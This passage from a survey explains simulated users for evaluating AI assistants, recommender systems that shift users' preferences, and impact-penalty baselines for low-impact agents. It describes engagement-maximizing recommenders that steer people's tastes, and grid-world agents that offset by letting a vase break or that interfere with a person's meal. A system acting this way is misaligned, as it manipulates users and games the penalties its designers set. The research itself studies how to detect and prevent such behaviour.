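In their example, half of all users open with request A and half with request B. The old assistant succeeded with every A and half of the Bs, while a stricter new assistant succeeds with half of the As and a tenth of the Bs. So two-thirds of the old assistant's successful users opened with A, but five-sixths of the new one's do. If a developer asks the clone to simulate successful users of the new assistant, it still opens with A two-thirds of the time.

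An evaluator could correct for this by weighting each simulated conversation by its true probability divided by its simulated probability. An A conversation would count 1.25 times and a B conversation 0.5 times. These weights have an average of 1 and a variance of 0.125.

In a longer conversation, every user message contributes its own weight, and the weights multiply. If each message adds a variance of at least η, the variance of the combined weight after T messages is at least

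(1 + η)^T − 1

With η at 0.125, this is about 0.8 after five messages, 2.2 after ten and 9.5 after 20. A few heavily weighted conversations then dominate the result. By a standard approximation, 1,000 simulated conversations with ten user messages each would provide no more information than about 310 conversations sampled from the correct distribution. With 20 messages each, the equivalent number would be about 95.

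A change of assistant doesn't always make η greater than zero, although the paper argues that it does. If the new assistant had halved both of the old success rates, two-thirds of its successful users would still have opened with A, and the clone would need no correction. The clone needs correction when the new assistant changes which users, or which messages, lead to the labeled outcome.

### Three remedies and how well they worked

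Dropping labels altogether would avoid both problems, but developers could then no longer choose which kind of user to simulate. Tennenholtz and colleagues propose three alternatives:

1. Use only traits that were fixed before the conversation, such as the user's age or initial goal.
2. Describe the user's state turn by turn. The annotator sees only the conversation up to each point and records the user's mood, mental effort and intentions. The clone learns to predict this state and then the message, so a simulated user's mood can change in response to the new assistant.
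3. Give the clone information about the assistant, such as the standing instructions its developer wrote for it. The clone can then learn from logs of several assistants how users' behavior varies with those instructions.

The first remedy is hard to apply to ordinary logs, which rarely record users' traits separately. The researchers tested it with "cognitive profiles", which include traits such as how well a person understands AI systems. But the annotator inferred the profiles from complete conversations, so the old assistant's behavior could still have influenced them.

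The first test used WildChat and didn't involve a new kind of assistant. These are some of the results for clones with and without labels:

| Users | Messages per conversation | Gave highly detailed requests | Refined their request step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 4.31 | 11.5% | 48.4% |
| Clone without labels | 3.55 | 11.3% | 32.3% |
| Clone with a summary of the whole conversation | 7.37 | 24.5% | 28.7% |
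| Clone with turn-by-turn states | 4.78 | 21.1% | 30.2% |

Turn-by-turn states largely corrected conversation length but not the other two measures, although the paper describes the distortions as resolved. The clone without labels also refined its requests much less often than people did. Look-ahead bias can't explain this, because that clone had no labels.

The second test comes much closer to measuring faithful reactions. The researchers trained clones on people's conversations with nine shopping assistants that recommended footwear, then paired the clones with four assistants that were not in the training data. Real people had also talked to those four, so the researchers could compare the clones' behavior with that of real people.

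One of the four, the "Efficient Matchmaker", had instructions to skip all pleasantries and use no more than 40 words:

| Users talking to the Efficient Matchmaker | Words per message | Expressed negative feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 11.7 | 11.9% |
| Clone with whole-conversation labels | 25.4 | 26.8% |
| Same, with the assistant's instructions | 13.2 | 16.4% |
| Clone with turn-by-turn states | 14.1 | 18.2% |
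| Same, with the assistant's instructions | 11.8 | 12.2% |

Combining the second and third remedies brought both figures very close to those for real people. Across all four assistants, the combination also kept the variation between conversations realistic. In conversations with six or more user messages, the variance in users' total word count was 1.07 times the human value with the combination and 7.19 times with whole-conversation labels, although the 95% confidence interval for the second figure was wide (1.18 to 16.27).

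These figures are averages over whole conversations, so they don't show whether simulated users objected to the same things as real ones. All the assistants recommended footwear, and the new ones differed from the old mainly in manner. A larger change, such as an assistant that places orders without asking, would be a harder test. The simulated users also talked to imitations of the four assistants, which the researchers made by training another language model on logged replies.

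The first two remedies together allow developers to simulate an impatient user without deciding in advance that the user will become frustrated. They set a starting mood and a rule for how quickly the user loses patience. In 500 simulated conversations with each assistant, this produced very different results from a label saying that the user "ends frustrated":

| Assistant | Real users who became frustrated | With the "ends frustrated" label | With a low-patience rule |
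|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, wordy expert | 13.4% | 77.4% | 38.6% |
| Very terse matchmaker | 11.9% | 75.6% | 32.4% |
| Enthusiastic rambler | 8.9% | 75.2% | 14.6% |
| Empathetic listener | 8.1% | 78.0% | 9.8% |

With the label, all four assistants look equally bad. The low-patience rule ranks them in the same order as real users do. But nobody identified beforehand which of those users were impatient, so there is no way to check whether 38.6% of the impatient ones would have become frustrated with the expert.

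### Replaying sessions with a different coding agent

Kim and colleagues tried to simulate individual people. They took 89 recorded sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, and prompted language models to play each developer in new sessions with other agents.

The researchers' own simulator, SWE-WhatIf, turns a session into a list of what the developer wanted. Each entry includes the criteria for accepting the work and any condition that led the developer to ask for it. For example, one developer asked an agent to change when a command shows its help text. A code review then suggested adding a short hint, and the developer asked for that too. In a replay with a new agent, the simulated developer asks for the hint only if a review suggests it.

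The main competing simulator, SWE-Together, is the one mentioned earlier that works from a script of the developer's own messages. Two other simulators received the same goals and criteria as SWE-WhatIf, but in a simple prompt.

To test how the simulators adapt, the researchers used the two agents described earlier, one repeating the actions that the real developer had objected to and one avoiding them. A language model picked out those actions from the recordings. The researchers scored each replay as

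share of goals met × (real developer's messages + 1) / (simulated developer's messages + 1)

so an agent scores higher if it needs less guidance. If an agent meets 80% of the goals and the real developer sent five messages after the opening request, it scores 1.6 when the simulated developer sends two messages and about 0.53 when they send eight.

| Simulator | Similarity to the real developer's next message (0–100) | Win rate of the agent that avoided the actions |
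|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 26.3 | 55.1% |
| Simple prompt, playing a terse colleague | 35.0 | 50.6% |
| SWE-Together | 51.3 | 55.6% |
| SWE-WhatIf | 53.2 | 66.3% |

Only SWE-WhatIf's result differed significantly from chance. A version that didn't imitate the developer's writing style also did fairly well, at 62.9%. The simple prompts contained the same goals and criteria, so knowing what the developer wanted wasn't enough. The simulator also had to track which requests applied to the new agent's work.

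SWE-Together came close to SWE-WhatIf on similarity because the similarity test always starts from the recorded conversation, where SWE-Together's scripted messages fit. When a new agent did something different, often none of the messages fit, and the simulated developer mostly accepted the work or told the agent to carry on. In 96.1% of SWE-Together's replays, the simulated developer gave at least one such passive reply where the real developer would have stepped in, compared with 5.6% for SWE-WhatIf.

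SWE-WhatIf's simulated user had a different weakness. In 52.2% of replays, it asked for work that the real developer had never requested, such as running the checks again.

The test with two agents checks whether a simulator favors the right agent, not whether its reactions match what the developer would have written. A simulator that exaggerated every complaint could still favor the right agent. The test also uses actions the developer is known to have disliked, so it doesn't cover an agent with a new bad habit.

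If the recorded session contains no evidence of how the developer feels about something, SWE-WhatIf assumes that the simulated developer ignores it. Kim and colleagues give the example of an agent that adds comments to the code when the recorded one did not. The simulated developer will never complain about them, even if the real developer hates such comments. Replays could therefore make an agent look better than it is if it has faults that the recorded agent did not.

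In a small user study, sixteen people supplied their own sessions and read replays of them with three agents. They marked 49% of the simulated messages as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. Three said the simulator kept insisting on something when they would have let it go. The participants made these judgments afterwards, and people may not know exactly how they would have replied at the time.

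### Simulated and real customers

Another approach is to have real people do the simulator's job. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) recruited 451 people to play customers in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. The people and 31 simulators worked through the same 165 tasks with the same agent.

The researchers combined measures of behavior, task success and customer ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Groups of real people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator scored 76.0.

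The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose language models that played customers, reaching 77.8% with some. These simulated customers were easier to serve because they tended to be polite and provide all the necessary details at once. When GPT-4o played the customer, for example, 49.0% of its messages were polite and 1.0% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29.0% of people's messages.

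Training simulators specifically to play the user didn't close the gap. Four simulators trained this way scored between 46.9 and 67.2, and the agent succeeded less often with them than with people. One of the four was UserLM, the clone that Suh and colleagues modeled theirs on.

A difference in tasks may explain why the specialized models did badly on τ-bench while Suh and colleagues found that a clone makes a better practice partner than a role-player. A τ-bench customer has to follow a detailed brief, such as booking a particular flight under certain conditions, and Zhou, Sun and colleagues think the specialized models had trouble following such instructions. Suh and colleagues used their clone for open-ended conversations, where there is less to get wrong.

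The researchers also tried telling a prompted simulator how real customers behave. In a 50-task trial, some of its behavior became more humanlike, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

This study shows that simulated customers generally behave differently from real ones, but it provides less evidence about how they react to a particular action. The index's "error reaction" component counts certain kinds of language in all of a customer's messages, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake. The participants were also playing a part and might have been less patient if they had really been trying to change a flight.

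Phan and colleagues also compared success rates on τ-bench. They report that an agent based on GPT-5.5 succeeded 63.6% of the time with real users and 82.4% to 84.4% when three leading language models played the customer. With simulators built for the purpose, the agent's success rate was within 10.3 percentage points of its rate with real users.

That human figure is the same as the one from the earlier study, which used GPT-5.2 as the agent. If Phan and colleagues took it from there, the comparison partly reflects a difference between the two agents. A success rate can also look realistic because errors cancel out, for example if the simulated customer is too helpful at the start and too confused later.

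### Faults that the usual evaluations miss

All of these comparisons depend on measures that can detect a bad simulator. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested such measures by creating faulty versions of a simulator, each with one of ten faults. They replayed real sessions with the normal and faulty versions, then checked whether the faulty ones scored lower.

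Some of the faults were crude, such as giving the user a different goal or ending the conversation early. Others affected how the user judged the agent. One made the simulated user approve broken work, and another made it more forgiving toward one selected agent. A third, based on the work of Tennenholtz and colleagues, turned a person's dissatisfaction with the original agent into a permanent trait, so that the simulated user stayed critical even when the new agent did everything right.

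The researchers tried three existing sets of measures. SimulatorArena's set detected six of the ten faults, VISTA's five and SWE-Together's six. The standard was generous: a fault counted as detected if any one measure in the set reliably gave the damaged version a lower score.

All three sets missed the user who favored one agent, even though the favoritism changed the agents' scores and ranking. This fault is hard to see in a single conversation because a friendly reply looks normal, and it becomes clear only when the same user responds differently to two agents that have done equally good work. Simulated users who approved broken work even received higher combined scores than the undamaged ones.

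Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then designed their own measures, which check whether a simulator ranks agents correctly, whether its users behave like real users as a group, and whether each simulated user keeps the goals and character of the person it represents. These measures detected all ten faults, but they may do less well on others, because the researchers designed them in response to the gaps they had found and tested them on the same faults. When they applied the measures to six simulators using 351 real sessions, no simulator came first on all three kinds.

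The undamaged version in these experiments was also a simulator, so the results show which measures can detect added damage, but not whether the undamaged version reacted as people would. As with the practice and test clones in Overcooked, comparing the two versions can't reveal an error they share.

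## Recommender systems: modeling users under a policy they have not met

A recommender system selects which videos, songs or products a person sees. Like developers of AI assistants, companies that run recommenders have logs of how people respond to the current system and want to predict how they would respond to the next one. People may use a recommender every day for years, and what it shows them can change what they like, which makes prediction harder.

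Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that developers should estimate how a recommender would change users' preferences before deploying it. Their main concern is recommenders trained by reinforcement learning to maximize long-term engagement. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content exists for them, so a recommender can increase engagement by shifting people toward those tastes. Ordinary engagement measures don't penalize such shifts.

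One method uses a learned user model to predict how people's preferences would change under a new recommender and how they would have changed under a reference policy that the researchers consider reasonably safe. It uses the difference between the two predictions as an impact penalty.

### Inferring preferences from choices

The logs record each *slate* (the items the user saw) and the item the user chose from it, but not the user's preferences. Carroll and colleagues represent preferences *u* and an item *x* as lists of numbers. The item's value to the user is the product *u·x*, which is high when the two match. They then assume a formula for how people choose:

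P(choose x | slate, u) ∝ (share of x in the slate) × exp(β × u·x)

As in Boltzmann rationality, a larger β means less random choices.

A neural network reads everything a user has seen and chosen so far, and outputs a probability for each set of preferences the user might now have. The formula converts these into a prediction of the next choice:

P(next choice | history, slate) = Σ P(next choice | slate, u) × P(u | history)

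Training fits the network's predictions to the logged choices, producing a clone that estimates preferences as an intermediate step. Unlike the 2019 Overcooked clones, it has a memory, so its simulated users can change.

The choice formula matters because the same choices can fit different preferences. Suppose a user who sees equal amounts of comedy and news picks comedy 73% of the time. This implies that comedy is worth 1 point more to them than news if β = 1, but only half a point more if β = 2. A model with the wrong β can therefore predict choices well and still overestimate or underestimate how strong people's preferences are.

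To predict the effect of a new recommender, the researchers run many rollouts in which the recommender picks the slates and the user model picks the items, then average the estimated preferences.

The old recommender may already have changed existing users' preferences, so another network estimates their initial preferences from their later choices. The researchers then simulate how those initial preferences would have developed under a different recommender. The estimate covers only a user's initial preferences, not other parts of their state of mind, such as what they expected to see next.

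### The reference preferences

The penalty compares the value of the items a user chose under two sets of preferences:

shift = Σ (value under the user's current preferences − value under the reference preferences)

If people would also have liked those items with the reference preferences, the shift is small. Carroll and colleagues use two references:

- *Initial preferences* are what the user liked at the start. This reference treats every change of taste as suspect, and the researchers call it very crude.
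- *Natural preference shifts* are how the user's preferences would have developed with a recommender that shows random items.

In the experiments, preferences and items are directions on a circle, and an item's value is the cosine of the angle between them, which ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose a user starts at 130° and would have drifted to 80° with random slates, but a recommender moves them to 270°, where they choose an item at 270°. The item has a value of 1 under their current preferences, −0.77 under their initial preferences, and −0.98 under the preferences they would have had with random slates. The shift is 1.77 measured against the initial preferences and 1.98 measured against the random-slate preferences.

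Subtracting the two shifts from engagement, with weights ν₁ and ν₂, gives

(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) × current value + ν₁ × value by initial preferences + ν₂ × value by random-slate preferences

The researchers trained their penalized systems with both weights at one third, which makes the three values count equally. The recommender then has to show items people would have liked with any of the three sets of preferences.

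This approach also penalizes some good changes. If someone comes to love jazz because of well-chosen recommendations, neither reference includes that change. The researchers accept this drawback because they consider it easier to list a few changes they trust than to define harmful ones.

### A random recommender is still a recommender

Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would know how preferences would develop if people could see and consider all the available content. Because nobody can do this, they use random slates instead, which they describe as an approximation to having no recommender.

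This is a rough approximation because the simulated users have to choose something from every slate, whereas a real person without a recommender could search or ask a friend. The researchers acknowledge that this is unrealistic and suggest adding an option to choose nothing. Even with that option, the user would still be looking at a list supplied by the system.

Displaying an item can greatly affect whether people choose it. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) models what two million Netflix users watched from a catalog of about 7,000 titles. In their model, recommending a title to an average user triples the chance that they watch it, so even a recommender that picked titles at random would influence what people watch. The model predicts that switching to random recommendations would reduce engagement by 16%. The paper treats the random case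 as the baseline effect of having any recommendations.

Logs can help estimate what people would do with random recommendations if the platform sometimes varies what it shows for reasons unrelated to the user. Zielnicki and colleagues modeled which titles people switch to when another title becomes less available or attractive. They checked the model's predictions against a randomized experiment that raised or lowered the share of recommendations from different categories, and found a correlation of 0.86. This supports using the model for changes in the mix of recommendations, but a completely random homepage would be a much larger change.

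The logs provide much less evidence about how people would behave without a recommender, because everyone in them had one. A platform could look at people who turned recommendations off, but whatever led them to do so probably also affects what they watch, which would make it a hidden common cause.

Initial preferences are easier to estimate, provided the logs go back to a user's first visits. Otherwise the model has to infer them from choices made after the recommender had begun to influence the user.

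### Results with simulated users

Nobody can observe a real person's true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. They adapted an economic model in which people drift toward preferences they expect to find rewarding, given what they have recently seen. All the users started with preferences near 130°. The researchers made users' choices less random near 80° and even less random near 270°, so that a recommender could earn the most engagement by moving users to 270°. With random slates, users mostly drifted toward 80°.

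They compared recommenders that maximize engagement with the next choice ("short-term") and over the whole interaction ("long-term"). These are the total values of the chosen items when the recommenders trained directly on the simulated people:

| Recommender | By current preferences (engagement) | By initial preferences | By random-slate preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
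| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-term with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty got the most engagement, but people ended up choosing things that had slightly negative value by their initial preferences. Adding the penalty largely prevented this. It also reduced engagement by about 30%, though the paper describes the loss as slight.

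The penalized long-term system had the highest sum, as expected, because it trained to maximize that sum. The more useful result is that it did almost as well when it trained on the learned user model instead of the simulated people. When the researchers then tested it on the simulated people, its sum was 15.52, compared with 16.05 when it trained on them directly. In this setting, the learned model was good enough to train a recommender that avoided large shifts.

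### How well the model estimated the shifts

The user model learned from 7,500 histories of ten choices each. On held-out histories, it predicted preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the true rules for how preferences changed. It still did so when the researchers gave it a somewhat incorrect choice formula, though larger errors made the results worse. It also closely reproduced how preferences changed on average when the slates were random.

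The training data covered the random recommender well, although the paper presents it as a new policy for the model. In half of the histories, the old recommender showed the random recommender's slate 80% of the time, so that slate made up about 40% of the data. If the old recommender drew each slate independently, roughly 400 of the training histories would contain only that slate. A hidden common cause wasn't a concern either, because the old recommender picked its slates without regard to the user.

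A recommender that keeps steering people in one direction is a harder test. The old recommender had shown slates concentrated on one kind of content, but it picked them at random, so the logs would almost never contain ten similar ones in a row. The published scores make it possible to compare the true and estimated shifts for such a system. These are the shifts from the random-slate reference for the long-term recommenders, calculated by subtracting the value by random-slate preferences from engagement:

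| Long-term recommender | True shift | Estimated shift |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, trained on the simulated people | 8.58 | 3.53 |
| No penalty, trained on the learned model | 8.23 | 5.01 |
| Penalty, trained on the simulated people | 0.71 | 1.54 |
| Penalty, trained on the learned model | 1.05 | 1.37 |

The model underestimated the large shifts and overestimated the small ones. For the recommenders trained on the simulated people, the true shift was about 12 times as large without the penalty as with it, but the estimated shift was only 2.3 times as large.

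One possible reason is that the model has to infer a user's original tastes from choices they made under the recommender being tested. If someone keeps choosing items near 270°, the model may estimate that they always liked such items, even if the recommender changed their taste. The estimates based on initial preferences fit this explanation. For the unpenalized recommender trained on the simulated people, the chosen items were worth −0.08 by people's true initial preferences, but 1.28 by the estimated ones.

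The estimates correctly gave both penalized systems much higher sums than both unpenalized ones, which is the comparison that matters most. Carroll and colleagues emphasize that the estimates still rank the recommenders correctly, but they reversed the order of the two penalized systems, whose true sums were close. The method seems better suited to spotting large differences between recommenders than to measuring how much a particular one changes people.

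The researchers say they can't guarantee that the results would carry over to real people, whose preferences also depend on their beliefs about the world and may take far more varied data to model. They deliberately chose a setting that rewards changing people's preferences, which some real platforms may not do. The method also needs someone to design the choice formula, and it assumes that a person's momentary choices reveal something worth calling a preference.

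### Tests against real changes of policy

Two later studies tested how user models react to a new recommender by comparing them with what real people did when a platform changed its policy. Neither measured changes in preferences.

Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, modeled people signing up for YouTube Music. New users scroll through a list of artists and select the ones they like, and the list changes in response to their selections. The researchers trained a user model on sessions with the existing method of picking artists, then simulated a new method that favors artists the user is likely to select. Google later launched the new method, so the researchers could check the forecast. These are the changes relative to the old method, with 95% confidence intervals:

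| | Users | Artists selected | Artists shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 200,000 | +1.36% (−0.11 to 2.83) | −1.02% (−1.74 to −0.31) |
| Live experiment | about 134,000 | −0.76% (−5.05 to 3.04) | −1.25% (−3.57 to 1.07) |
| After launch | 500,000 | +1.17% (−0.03 to 2.36) | −0.78% (−1.15 to −0.41) |

The simulation came closer to the final result than the live experiment did. The model predicted individual selections about as accurately after the launch as on its training data. But the new method changed behavior by only about 1%, so a model that predicted no change would also have been nearly right. Hsu and colleagues say that such forecasts can be useful when the training data are varied and the new policy isn't radically different from the old ones, and that both conditions held here.

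In a further test, they compared three versions of another method. The simulation correctly ranked the versions by how many artists people selected, though a random ranking would be correct one time in six. It did not correctly identify the version that showed people the most artists.

The model may also have had a mild form of the look-ahead bias found in simulated users of AI assistants. The researchers estimated each person's musical tastes from what they listened to in the weeks after signing up, and the artists they had selected under the old method partly influenced that listening. The researchers expect this influence to weaken as people listen for longer.

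Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *UserArena*, provide a more demanding comparison. An online shopping platform had tested two ways of ranking products on real customers and measured the difference in how often people clicked on what they saw. The researchers ran the same two rankings with eight user simulators, giving each ranking 5,000 simulated customers. Five of the simulators had trained on shopping data:

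| Simulator | Predicting the next type of action (F1, higher is better) | Simulated effect as a share of the real effect |
|---|---|---|
| AlignUSER | 0.33 | 2% |
| Shop-R1 | 0.34 | 16% |
| STA | 0.40 | 30% |
| Customer-R1 | 0.41 | 19% |
| OPTD (the researchers' own) | 0.42 | 71% |

Customer-R1 and OPTD predicted a real shopper's next action almost equally well, but OPTD's simulated customers reacted nearly four times as strongly to the change in ranking. A good score on logged behavior was again weak evidence that a model would react faithfully.

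All five trained simulators underestimated the effect. Two general-purpose language models, GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, overestimated it, predicting 158% and 215% of the real effect. The small language model underlying the trained simulators barely reacted before training, at 0.4% of the real effect. These results come from a single comparison between two rankings, and Zhao and colleagues report neither the size of the real effect nor margins of error, so some differences between simulators could be due to chance.

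A simulator that barely reacts to what it is shown would estimate preference shifts poorly, because it would predict much the same future under any recommender. But a simulator could also predict clicks accurately and still be wrong about how tastes develop over months. To test that, a platform could randomly assign people to different recommenders and occasionally show everyone the same varied slate of items. Differences in what the groups chose from it would show how far the recommenders had changed their tastes, and the platform could compare those differences with the simulator's predictions.

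## What a no-action baseline asks of a human model

The recommender penalty compared people's preferences with those they would have had under random recommendations. Most other research on impact penalties compares against a world in which the agent does nothing. In a hospital or a kitchen, that baseline requires predicting what people do around an idle machine, and there are few records of this behavior.

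### How an impact penalty works

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, treat an impact penalty as two separate choices, a baseline state and a measure of how far the world has moved from it. At every step, the agent receives

r(s_t, a_t) − β × d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})

where r is the reward for the task, s_{t+1} is the state after the agent's action, s'_{t+1} is the baseline state, d is the deviation between them, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, a robot walks around a vase instead of breaking it to save a few steps, but still breaks eggs when someone asks for an omelette.

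The simplest deviation measure is how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase loses nothing more by breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore propose *relative reachability*:

d(s_t; s'_t) = (1/number of states) × Σ max(R(s'_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

The sum runs over all states s, and R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from x to s. In its simplest form, R is 1 if the agent can reach s from x and 0 if it can't. If there are ten states, and the agent could reach eight of them from the baseline but only five of those eight from where it is now, the deviation is 3/10. States that have become easier to reach don't reduce it.

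### The three baselines

Let s_t^(k) be the state at step t if the agent acts as it really did for the first k steps and does nothing afterwards. The baselines are then:

| Baseline | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | s'_t = s_0 | The world when the agent began |
| Inaction | s'_t = s_t^(0) | The world now if the agent had never acted |
| Stepwise inaction | s'_t = s_t^(t−1) | The world now if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action |

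Krakovna and colleagues tested these baselines in small grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry person, who eats it if it arrives. The agent only has to reach a goal square. With relative reachability and the starting-state baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because once the person has eaten, it can no longer reach any state that contains the sushi. With either inaction baseline, the agent left the dish alone, since the person would have eaten the sushi anyway.

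In another world, a vase on the belt breaks when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. With the inaction baseline and a version of relative reachability that counts travel time, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt, which is called *offsetting*. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so saving it incurs a penalty that the agent can end by letting it break. The stepwise baseline removes this incentive by penalizing each action only once, at the step where the agent takes it.

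Looking back only one step misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next step, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. An *inaction rollout* fixes this. The designer simulates the future twice, once after the agent acts and once after it does nothing, with the agent idle from then on in both. The designer then compares s_{t+k}^(t) with s_{t+k}^(t−1) for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

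Krakovna and colleagues weight the steps of each branch by (1 − γ)γ^k, so later steps count slightly less. Suppose the vase breaks two steps after the agent puts it on the belt. The reachability of a state with an intact vase is 1 throughout the branch without the action, but falls to 0 from k = 2 in the branch with it. The weighted difference between the branches is γ², or about 0.98 if γ is 0.99, so the agent receives almost the full penalty for breaking the vase when it puts it on the belt.

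### Nobody in these worlds reacts to the agent

The belt moves one square after each of the agent's actions, whatever the action. The person at the end only eats what arrives and doesn't react when the agent takes the dish or stands still. The vase world contains no people.

In the 2018 experiments, a perfect model of the environment made the baseline easy to compute by supplying the outcome of doing nothing. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, instead let the agent learn that outcome from experience. They assumed that the state would stay the same wherever the agent had not yet tried doing nothing. This worked about as well as an exact model in their grid worlds. In a hospital, the same assumption would mean predicting that a nurse in mid-stride stays still if the robot had never tried doing nothing in that situation.

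People are also less predictable than a conveyor belt. The 2020 paper's proof that its method gives the agent no reason to interfere with events like the sushi dinner holds only for deterministic environments. Suppose a nurse waits 70% of the time and squeezes past 30% of the time, whatever the robot does. If the designer simulates her once in each branch, the two branches disagree in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of cases, although the robot has had no effect on her. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes under the agent's actions and under the baseline, instead of comparing two individual futures. The clone would then have to get the whole distribution of responses right in both branches.

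### Adding a person who reacts

Take the hospital delivery robot again. It starts work at eight, carrying medicines from the pharmacy to a ward, and at eleven it puts a crate down in a doorway. What the clone of the nurse must predict depends on the baseline:

- *Starting state*: nothing, because the baseline is simply the ward at eight o'clock.
- *Inaction*: three hours beside a robot that has not moved since eight. By eleven the nurse may have fetched the medicines herself, phoned the pharmacy or tried to restart the robot. The clone supplies P(response | robot idle since the start, do(nothing)) at every step.
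- *Stepwise inaction*: one response to a robot that worked normally all morning and has just stopped in the doorway with the crate in its arms, or P(response | real history, do(nothing)).
- *Stepwise inaction with rollouts*: two sequences of responses. The robot stands idle in both, but in one it has put the crate on the floor and in the other it is still holding it. The nurse might step over the crate in the first and try to take it from the robot in the second.

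With one-second steps, the inaction baseline at eleven o'clock requires a simulated sequence of 10,800 steps. A one-minute rollout requires two sequences of about 60 steps, both starting from a real event. Errors have less time to build up in the short sequences, but the designer has to run a new pair for every decision.

Full inaction also takes the simulated nurse further from the real one, who has relied on the robot all morning and may have taken on another patient because of it. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, warn that an agent trying to reverse changes it made long ago could do severe harm, because people may have made decisions based on those changes. A clone needs a memory so that it can show this dependence building up in the real world but not in the baseline.

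Measuring deviation with relative reachability also requires predicting how the nurse would react to whatever the robot might do next, because whether the robot can still reach the pharmacy may depend on whether she lets it through. This is true even with the starting-state baseline. In the 2018 experiments, the agent estimated reachability from the moves it had already seen and assumed that the same action always has the same result.

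Researchers disagree about which of the two inaction baselines to use. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues argued for returning to full inaction. In their example, an agent has to open the front door to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase. With stepwise inaction and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, because the rollout has it stand idle beside the open door. The penalty is the same whether or not the agent later shuts the door, and the broken vase is the default outcome from then on, so the agent has no incentive to shut the door. Full inaction compares the outcome with a house in which nobody opened the door, which gives the agent an incentive to shut it.

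If another person is in the house and would shut the door herself, the vase survives the rollout and the agent receives no penalty for opening it. But in the rollout she sees a robot standing motionless at an open door. She might decide that it has broken down and shut the door, or leave it open because the robot seems about to go out. Years of records from before the robot arrived would show how she treats open doors, but not how she reacts when a robot is standing at one.

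### An idle agent is not an absent one

Designers have used "doing nothing" to mean several things. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, compare the world with one in which the AI was never successfully turned on. They imagine the start signal passing through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it, so that the AI can assign a meaningful probability to never having started. Krakovna and colleagues use a "no-op" action, defined as having the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. Lindner and colleagues note in passing that these baselines differ, because an agent can influence its environment just by being present.

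With people around, the difference between an absent robot and an idle one can be large. If the robot is absent, the doorway is free, and the hospital would have put a porter on the rota to carry the medicines. An idle robot blocks the doorway, and the nurse may wait for it because medicines are its job. The choice of baseline also determines what counts as impact. A delivery changes little compared with an absent robot, because the porter would have made it, but a lot compared with an idle one, because the ward would otherwise have no medicines.

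A machine that someone failed to start is a different case. Armstrong and Levinstein observe in a footnote that if the signal were blocked, people would probably just try turning the AI on again, and they leave this problem to methods outside their paper. They also suggest sealing the AI in a box so that nobody can see whether it is running, which would stop people from reacting to its mere existence. That could work for a program that occasionally sends a message, but not for a robot in a corridor, where people can see it.

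Another of their ideas is to put a substitute in the box, such as a person or a simple chatbot, that answers if the AI is off, so people receive a message either way. Like the random recommender, the substitute has effects that people can experience, so the designer could record their reactions.

The designer also has to decide when inaction begins. If the baseline starts this morning, the nurse has months of experience with the robot and expects it to move. If it starts on the day the robot arrived, she has never seen it do anything, and after a week she may treat it as furniture. Both baselines can be described as "the agent never acted", but a clone needs different records for each.

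### Which records cover which branch

Different kinds of records give a clone different chances of learning these reactions:

| Records | Agent that has never acted | Agent that has just stopped | Agent idle long after its last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | Only if people ignore an idle machine | No | No |
| A human partner | Rarely | Yes, for ordinary pauses | Rarely |
| An earlier agent at work | No | If it sometimes paused | Mostly during breakdowns |
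| An earlier agent with random pauses | Only if some pauses last from the start | Yes | Up to the length of the pauses |

Records made without the agent suit a baseline in which the agent is absent, provided that nothing else about the place has changed since. Using them for a baseline in which the agent is present but idle requires the assumption that people treat it as an inert object or ignore it entirely.

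Records of people playing together contain many short pauses but fewer long ones. In the 2019 Overcooked games, players waited on about 55% of steps, so a clone has many examples of a partner who does nothing for one step. If every step were an independent draw, the roughly 18,000 steps recorded per layout would contain about 20 runs of ten or more waits by a given player, but on average only 0.05 runs of 20 or more. Real waits cluster, so the true numbers are higher. However, cooks often pause because a soup is cooking, and their partners can see why. An idle agent in a rollout stops wherever it happens to be, possibly in the middle of a corridor holding an onion. Games in which one player did nothing throughout would help, but the researchers' filter on low scores probably removed them.

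An earlier agent's records may include breakdowns, which show people near a motionless robot. But a power cut that stops the robot also gives the nurses other things to do, and someone may have hung an "out of order" sign on the robot. Both are hidden common causes unless the log includes them.

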